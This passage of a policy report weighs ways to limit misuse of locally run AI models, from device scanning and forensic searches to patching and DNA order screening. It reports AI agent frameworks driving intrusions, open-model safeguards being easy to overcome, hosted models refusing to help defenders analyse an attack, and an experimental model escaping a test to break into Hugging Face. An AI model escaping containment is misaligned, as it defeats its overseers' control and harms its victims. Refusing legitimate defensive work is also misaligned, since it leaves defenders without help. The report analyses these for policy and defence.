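| All | 100,980 | 9,899,020 | 10,000,000 |

Only about 1 in 102 of the people flagged is an offender. If π is the share of offenders, s the chance of flagging an offender and f the chance of flagging an innocent person, the probability that a flagged person is an offender is

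πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

Because π is only 0.0001 here, f matters far more than s. For half of the flagged people to be offenders, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01%. Investigating the original list at ten hours per flag would take about a million hours, or a year's work for some 600 people.

A second check would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. If it were also 99% accurate, about 980 offenders and 1,000 innocent people would remain flagged. But a novelist's murder scene that sets off one detector is likely to set off the next.

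Even 99% is a generous assumption. In cooperative data centres, classifiers have reached 95% at telling AI training from other computing, according to Ansari. Recognising criminal intent is much harder. If the detector were right about 95% of offenders and 95% of innocent people, it would flag about 500,000 innocent people and 950 offenders.

A much smaller share of the people flagged are innocent when investigators start with a smaller group whose members are more likely to be offenders. If half of 2,000 people who bought an illegal image generator were offenders, the same 99% detector would flag 990 offenders and 10 innocent people.

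### Apple's photo scanning

Apple designed a system that largely avoided this problem but still dropped it. In August 2021 it announced that iPhones would check photos for known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would calculate a fingerprint for each photo, designed to stay the same after small changes such as resizing, and compare it with fingerprints supplied by child protection organisations. Apple would learn nothing about an account until the account had about 30 matches. An employee would then look at the matching images and report any that showed child abuse.

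One innocent photo might match by chance, but the threshold of 30 matches made it very unlikely that an account would be flagged by mistake. Apple put the chance at less than one in a trillion per account per year. Researchers soon produced unrelated images with matching fingerprints, which raised concerns about deliberate false matches, although the human check would have caught most of them.

Security researchers and civil liberties groups mainly objected that a phone able to search for one list of images could search for any list, and that governments would demand such searches. Apple said it would refuse. It paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022, later explaining that such scanning could lead to mass surveillance and give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit.

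A scanner for misuse of local models would have a harder task than the one Apple proposed in 2021. Apple's was meant to find copies of particular images that are illegal almost everywhere, and only among photos being uploaded to its own servers. A scanner for misuse of a general model would have to judge new text that never leaves the device, under laws that vary by country. No company controls the software on every PC the way Apple controls it on every iPhone. The closest equivalent to Apple's proposal would be a search for a short list of models that generate child abuse images, where matching might be accurate enough. That search would still face the 2021 objection to scanning people's devices at all.

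### The music industry's lawsuits

The recording industry tried to enforce copyright against millions of private individuals by punishing a few of them. It began on 8 September 2003 by suing 261 people who had shared songs online. Five years later, it had sued, settled with or threatened at least 30,000 people, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposed the campaign (EFF, 2008). Most settled for between $3,000 and $11,000.

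The lawsuits had an immediate effect. Mail & Guardian's *Industry crackdown slows song-swapping* (2004) reported that the share of American internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in May 2003 to 14% in November and December. By mid-December the industry had sued a little over 400 people, or roughly one for every 45,000 who were still downloading. People respond to the risk they imagine, and newspapers covered the lawsuits heavily, including one against a twelve-year-old girl in public housing.

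The figures probably exaggerate the drop. The survey asked people by telephone about something that had just become risky to admit, and it didn't separate free downloads from paid ones. Part of the effect also faded quickly. Pew Research Center estimated that the number of downloaders rose from 18 million to 23 million by early 2004, although nearly 6 million people said they had stopped because of the lawsuits.

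The music industry brought 30,000 cases in five years, so each of the 23 million downloaders had about a 1 in 770 chance of being sued. At the usual settlement amounts, the expected cost per person was between $4 and $14 over the five years. The true chance was lower, because many other people started downloading during that time. In 2008 EFF judged file sharing more popular than ever. Intellectual Property Watch's *Both Sides Claim Victory in US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (2008) reports that the industry saw the campaign as a success, but the industry stopped filing such suits in large numbers at the end of that year.

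The recording industry made enough mistakes in its file-sharing lawsuits to be embarrassing. It accused a grandmother of using a program that didn't run on her type of computer, and sued a woman who had died months earlier. An internet address identifies a subscription rather than a person. Most of those accused found it cheaper to settle than to hire a lawyer.

Rules against private use of AI would be much harder to enforce than rules against music sharing. People who shared music offered their files to strangers, so investigators could run the same program, search for a song and record the addresses that offered it. Someone who runs a model at home doesn't offer anything to others that investigators could find this way. Record companies also knew what they had lost and could pay for lawyers, while the victim of a fake image often doesn't know who made it. Listeners eventually got cheap,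 legal services that were more convenient than piracy, which made the law easier to obey, but fraudsters have no lawful substitute for a model that helps with fraud.

The precedent fits the distribution of banned models through file-sharing networks fairly well. People who do this are visible in the same way as people who shared songs, so police could identify some of them. A few well-publicised prosecutions might discourage casual distributors for a while.

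### Searching a device after a crime

Most of these methods involve searching for a suspect among millions of users. Police usually start with a harm and look for the person who caused it. In Steven Anderegg's case, Meta reported his Instagram messages, and nobody had to detect the image model on his laptop first.

A seized computer can reveal more than any of the other sources. It may hold the model, the prompts, the results and the dates, which together can show what the person intended as well as what they did. But police can't always unlock a device, and people can delete files. If a family shares the computer, it may also be unclear who typed what.

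Each examination is deeply intrusive, but it affects one household and normally requires a judge's approval. The work grows with the number of suspects instead of the number of users. If an examination takes 40 hours, 1,000 examinations take 40,000 hours, about 4% of the time needed to follow up the flags from the 99% detector.

This approach raises q for people whose actions reach other people, such as fraudsters, hackers and those who send fake images to their victims. It does little about someone who keeps illegal images to himself, unless a download record or an accomplice leads the police to him. It also comes too late to prevent a catastrophe.

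## Limiting harm outside the device

Another approach is to make harmful uses of a model fail when they reach the outside world, since searching a suspect's computer helps only after the harm is done. A hacker's activity on a laptop may be invisible to others, but the attack has to enter somebody else's network, whose owner can notice or block it. A person who wants to make a dangerous virus needs laboratory supplies, which companies can refuse to sell. These defences also work against people who ignore licences and laws, whichever model they use and wherever it runs.

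Defences outside the device have to be ready before an attack, and most of the people who must build and pay for them had no say in the model's release.

### Open models in the attacks of autumn 2026

On 29 October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike described a campaign by a China-linked group that it calls Vapor Panda. The group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in the 11 days from 17 October. The targets included foreign ministries, telecom companies and 19 American organisations in industries including semiconductors, defence and nuclear power, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*.

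The group used ARTEX, a free program that connects a language model to hacking tools. It gives the model a command line, a shared record of what it has found, and a planner that divides an intrusion among several agents. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that the group ran ARTEX mainly on a DeepSeek model, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A human operator gave the agents instructions in Mandarin. CrowdStrike saw ARTEX send more than 1,500 commands an hour, while a person at a keyboard typically sends up to 40.

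It is less clear how many of the attacks succeeded. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) gives the company's estimate that the group broke into about 140 of its targets, though the company has only moderate confidence in some of those cases. CrowdStrike confirmed what the attackers did once inside, such as installing a backdoor, at nine organisations. It counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, before the month was over. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks and can't see every network, so its counts are better evidence of growth than of the total.

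In November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a similar trend, with a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC attributed the attacks' speed and low cost to automated attack programs combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models, so we can't tell from the statement how many attackers used open models.

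Other reports suggest that open models are useful to attackers. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, said that the safeguards on older open models are easy to overcome (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). He described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the operator named the target and asked the model to find a way in. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how a website handled database queries. The NCSC has also seen Russian groups retrain open models for intelligence work, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

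As recently as July, however, an expert quoted in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) said hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT because open models required more expertise and computing power. Programs such as ARTEX may have since reduced the need for expertise, though not for computing power.

None of these reports establishes that an attacker ran a model on a personal device. ARTEX would allow it, since it works with any service that uses OpenAI's programming interface, which local programs such as Ollama can imitate. But its planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens during a single intrusion. A home computer that read 2,000 tokens a second would need about eight days for that, although reusing earlier calculations could save a lot of time. Vapor Panda attacked more than 200 targets in 11 days, so it probably used servers, either its own or a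 provider's.

The victim's logs record which commands arrived but not where the model ran. CrowdStrike knew more in this case because it recovered transcripts of the operator's instructions. Investigators will rarely have such transcripts, so they may miss local use.

ARTEX has spread much as model weights do. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate, including a paid edition.

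### The adaptation period

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that society should use the time before a new AI capability spreads to strengthen its defences. This is the adaptation period described earlier, which she calls an adaptation buffer. A new capability is expensive at first, but its cost falls quickly, and more and more people can obtain it. Keeping it from all of them permanently would require increasingly intrusive controls.

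*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) classifies such defences by when they take effect. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Aim | Against a cyberattack | Against an engineered virus |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid the harmful use | Arrest people who sell attack tools | Refuse suspicious orders for DNA |
| Defend, so that the use does no damage | Patch software, limit what each account can reach | Protective masks, cleaner indoor air |
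| Remedy the damage | Restore systems from backups | Test, treat and vaccinate |

Whether the adaptation period is long enough depends on how quickly the defence can be ready. If G is the gap between the capability's first appearance and its arrival among a group of users, d the delay before defenders start work, and w the time the work takes, the margin is

G − d − w

One example is the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. Landolt and colleagues estimated that a defender with this model needs about 10 weeks to find a flaw and ship a patch, and that users take about 9 more weeks to install it. The total, w, is about 4.4 months. The table compares a defender who started at once with one who started three months later.

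| Who gets the ability | Gap | Expected arrival | Margin, immediate start | Margin, three months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers who can pay for servers | 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 | −0.4 to +2.6 months | −3.4 to −0.4 months |
| Home users, by Epoch AI's range | 6 to 12 months | October 2026 to April 2027 | +1.6 to +7.6 months | −1.4 to +4.6 months |
| Home users, by Ahmad Osman's forecast | About 23 months | Early 2028 | About +19 months | About +16 months |

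The last row uses the nearly two-year lag implied by Osman's prediction about GLM-5.2. With that lag, home users would get Mythos Preview's abilities 11 to 17 months later than Epoch AI's range suggests.

Osman's date seems more realistic for hacking than Epoch AI's range, which is based on science questions, general knowledge, a composite index and people's votes on chatbot answers. None of these requires a model to work through a long intrusion, and small models are worst at long tasks. But it would be unwise to count on having until 2028, because a good attack program can make up for some of a model's weaknesses.

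The evidence about attackers with servers is mixed. The House Homeland Security Committee cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. If that model was GLM-5.3, published in August, the ability took about four months to reach an open model. Yet Epoch AI lists a result that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models in hacking, which would make it comparable to those from early 2026. The two results may come from different kinds of test.

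The calculation covers a single flaw, and an organisation with thousands would need much longer. It also assumes defenders know when the period began. A developer may have a capable model for months before telling anybody, or may not notice a dangerous ability until somebody outside finds it. Criminals can also shorten the period by stealing weights or buying access from a reseller. The measured gap is therefore best treated as the most time defenders can count on, though they may get longer.

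### Early access and the speed of patching

Giving defenders a model first is meant to increase the margin by reducing d to zero, at least for those who get it. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview did this for the selected organisations, and Z.ai's warnings before it published GLM-5.3 did something similar without giving everyone the model. Both depend on the developer to decide who needs help. A large software maker is an obvious choice because its patch can protect millions of customers. A small hospital is less likely to be chosen, and may not have anyone who could use the model if it were.

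Early access has to lead to installed patches. In June 2026, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI could transform hacking within months. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by late September, software makers had issued patches at record rates and no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. The NCSC later observed a rise in attacks that it dated from September. Defenders had used the summer to issue patches, but many known weaknesses remained.

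A patch can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions to find the flaw it fixed. Researchers sometimes also publish code that demonstrates the flaw. CrowdStrike (2026) examined attacks in the first half of the year on flaws that had such code publicly available, and found that 88% of the attacks it observed took place within 48 hours of the code's publication. This figure is a share of observed attacks, not of flaws, most of which may never be attacked.

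Two days is much shorter than the nine weeks users take to install a patch. Suppose that installation times follow an exponential distribution, meaning users update a constant fraction of the remaining machines each day, and that the demonstration code appears on the same day as the patch.

| Average time to install | Machines still vulnerable after 48 hours |
|---|---|
| Nine weeks | 97% |
| One week | 75% |
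| Three days | 51% |
| One day | 14% |

Automatic updates can protect more machines than finding flaws a little sooner would. They are normal on phones and browsers but harder to use on hospital equipment or factory controls, where an update may stop something important from working.

Researchers quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *China-Linked Threat Actors Weaponize New Vulnerabilities in Under a Day* think frontier models are probably also increasing the number of disclosed flaws, so organisations have more to fix in less time. But TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* attributes a series of outages affecting banks and American air traffic control in autumn 2026 to updates that organisations rushed out for fear of AI-assisted attacks.

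Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks this difficulty gives attackers an advantage. An attacking agent can tell whether an exploit has worked and try again if it hasn't. A defending agent often can't tell whether it has made a network safer, and its mistakes can break live systems, so a person has to approve its riskier actions and answer for them. Chismon advises organisations to begin with low-risk tasks, such as summarising reports of new threats, and to judge further automation partly by how many systems it could affect and whether its actions could be undone.

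This advantage is smaller when attackers rely on old weaknesses. The NCSC said that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen, and that none of the weaknesses was new. An organisation can replace passwords and keys that never expire with short-lived ones, and it can restrict what each account can reach so that one stolen password doesn't open the whole network. These steps help even against an attack program that nobody has seen before.

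Current agents are also easy to notice. ARTEX leaves its name in files and accounts, and its trial and error produces hundreds of log entries. A defender who watches for sudden bursts of activity can catch it without knowing which model controls it. The NCSC warns that future programs may be harder to notice, although an agent that sends fewer commands to avoid detection would lose some speed.

### Open models as defensive tools

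Open models can help defenders, as one did after the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. Hosted models refused to analyse the attack, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from another developer, on its own machines. According to preliminary accounts in an essay for the Atlantic Council, the attacker was an experimental model from OpenAI, a closed developer, and had escaped from a test.

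The local model did not refuse to examine real attack code, and Hugging Face could use it without sending sensitive logs to another company during an emergency. A provider of hosted models could avoid refusals by approving security teams in advance and removing some filters for them. But those teams would still have to send their logs to the provider, and a team that had not applied before an attack would have to wait for approval while the attack continued.

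But GLM-5.2 is far too large for a home computer, and Hugging Face has expert staff. The case supports letting competent organisations run capable models themselves. It is weaker evidence for giving the same models to everybody, since developers could in principle license weights to vetted security teams. However, a leak from any of those teams would make the weights public.

### Who pays for cyber defence

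Most of the cost falls on the organisations that own the computers. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, says that for decades "we have collectively got away with doing tech on the cheap". Each organisation has a reason to spend too little on security, because it saves the full cost of any protection it skips but suffers only part of the resulting damage. Attackers can also use its computers to reach its customers and suppliers.

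Governments can pay for defences that many organisations share. The UK has announced £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a system that will use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure. A further £70 million will go to a centre that looks for vulnerabilities across the economy. The two sums come to less than £2 per UK resident. The money can help find flaws, but system owners still have to fix most of them.

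Limiting harm outside the device involves coordination among the model's developer, software makers, computer owners and government agencies, but it doesn't require an agreement with users of local models. The developer has to warn software makers before it releases a model, and they have to ship patches that customers can install safely. A government agency can pass warnings between competitors. Volunteers maintain much of the open-source software that companies rely on, and a flood of AI-generated bug reports could overwhelm them unless someone pays for their time.

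### Screening orders for DNA

In biology, the companies that make custom DNA for researchers can help limit harm. A company can compare the sequence a customer orders with those of dangerous viruses and toxins, then ask why the customer needs any part that matches. This check works whether the customer got the idea from a hosted model, a model on their own device or a textbook.

Companies in the International Gene Synthesis Consortium have agreed to screen sequences and customers. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial capacity, which leaves a malicious customer with other places to order from. Members can also make mistakes. In a test reported in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies filled them.

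Better screening at each company is only part of the solution. Suppose that every company stops a dangerous order 90% of the time and that their mistakes are independent. A customer who tries five companies has a chance of

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 41%

of getting the order through at least once. If the first company to stop the order warns the others and they all refuse that customer, the chance falls to 10%. Sharing warnings can therefore help as much as a large improvement in the software. It also requires competitors to exchange information about their customers, some of whom will be honest researchers with unusual requests.

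The law has done little to make screening of DNA orders universal. In 2024 the White House issued a framework under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from companies that screen. An executive order in May 2025 told officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. At the start of 2026, no general American law required DNA companies to screen their orders. The UK had published voluntary guidance, and the European Commission had proposed compulsory screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act.

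A rule that depends on research funding would miss private buyers, who may most need checking. A rule for every DNA seller would cover them, but only in the countries that adopt it. Small machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA need similar checks built in, because the laboratory places no order that a company could check.

AI can also make screening harder. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening against Generative Protein Design Tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to redesign harmful proteins on a computer so that their sequences looked unfamiliar. Existing screening software missed many of them. Before publishing, the researchers told the software's makers about the weakness and worked with them on improvements. The improved versions caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.

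Companies that sell synthetic DNA pay for screening software and for staff to review suspicious orders, while everyone benefits. A company that skips the checks can charge less and deliver sooner. Non-profit groups offer free screening software, but companies still need staff to investigate the matches. A legal requirement to screen would stop companies from undercutting competitors by skipping the checks. Companies would then pass the cost on to customers through slightly higher prices, unless governments subsidised it.

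### Whether attack outpaces defence in biology

Screening can stop someone from making a virus, but it can't contain one that is already spreading. Dario Amodei of Anthropic fears that defence would then lag years behind attack. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines, as an example of how slow even a well-funded response can be.

Covid-19 supports his argument about distribution more than his argument about design. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the first Western regulator authorised a vaccine that December. But only about half of the world's population was fully vaccinated by the end of 2021. AI might shorten the design stage, which was already quick, but it would do less to speed up clinical trials, build factories or persuade people to accept the vaccine.

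The adaptation period is too short for such a response. SecureBio found OpenAI's June 2026 flagship highly capable in biology with its filters off. By Epoch AI's range, a model with similar ability would run on a gaming graphics card between December 2026 and June 2027. This will probably take longer, because small models store fewer facts and some developers filter dangerous biology out of their training data. Even an extra year would leave little time to pass a screening law and implement it in several countries.

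A chatbot's written advice doesn't give an attacker laboratory skill, and the attacker may fail for reasons the chatbot can't diagnose. Some defences, such as stockpiled masks, better ventilation and sewage testing for early detection, also work against many diseases, so governments can prepare them without knowing which virus is coming. These defences are expensive and show no obvious return until an outbreak, so they are easy to cut from a budget. Neighbouring countries also benefit from early detection without paying for it, so international funding would help.

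### Who gains from broad access

The companies that signed the July 2026 letter on open weights argued that broad access helps defenders. Amodei thought the opposite was at least as likely. Whether broad access helps defenders depends on who can use the capability and how quickly a defence can reach the people it is meant to protect.

| Area | Probable effect of broad access | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
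| Software that its maker can update automatically | Favours defenders in time | One repair can protect every user within days |
| Old or rarely updated systems | Favours attackers | Flaws become easier to find, but repairs are slow |
| Investigation of attacks | Favours defenders | Teams can examine sensitive evidence without a provider |
| Engineered viruses | Favours attackers | One success may be enough, and defence takes years |

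The first row describes the letter's best case. A software maker can search its source code for flaws before release, whereas an attacker often has to work from the finished product. Each repair is also permanent, so the attacker has to find a new flaw. Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does great damage but clears away the brush that feeds such fires. The internet as a whole would benefit in the long term, but this would not help organisations that lose their data before then.

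Developers may also be able to train models to help defenders more than attackers. According to Ding and Anderson, recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot combine weaker offensive abilities with better defensive ones. These abilities overlap, because a defender who finds a flaw has done much of an attacker's work. Still, a model can be good at explaining and repairing a flaw without being equally good at running a long attack.

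The people who most need a model's biology skills are fairly few, and they work in laboratories, vaccine companies and health agencies. Many of these organizations could use a hosted model instead. Publishing the weights would help the rest, but it would also give those skills to people a provider would have refused. That is no reason to restrict access to most biology skills, which are harmless. But defenders would gain little from open weights that include the narrow set of skills needed to make a virus spread or kill more effectively, and a single attacker could use those skills to do enormous harm.
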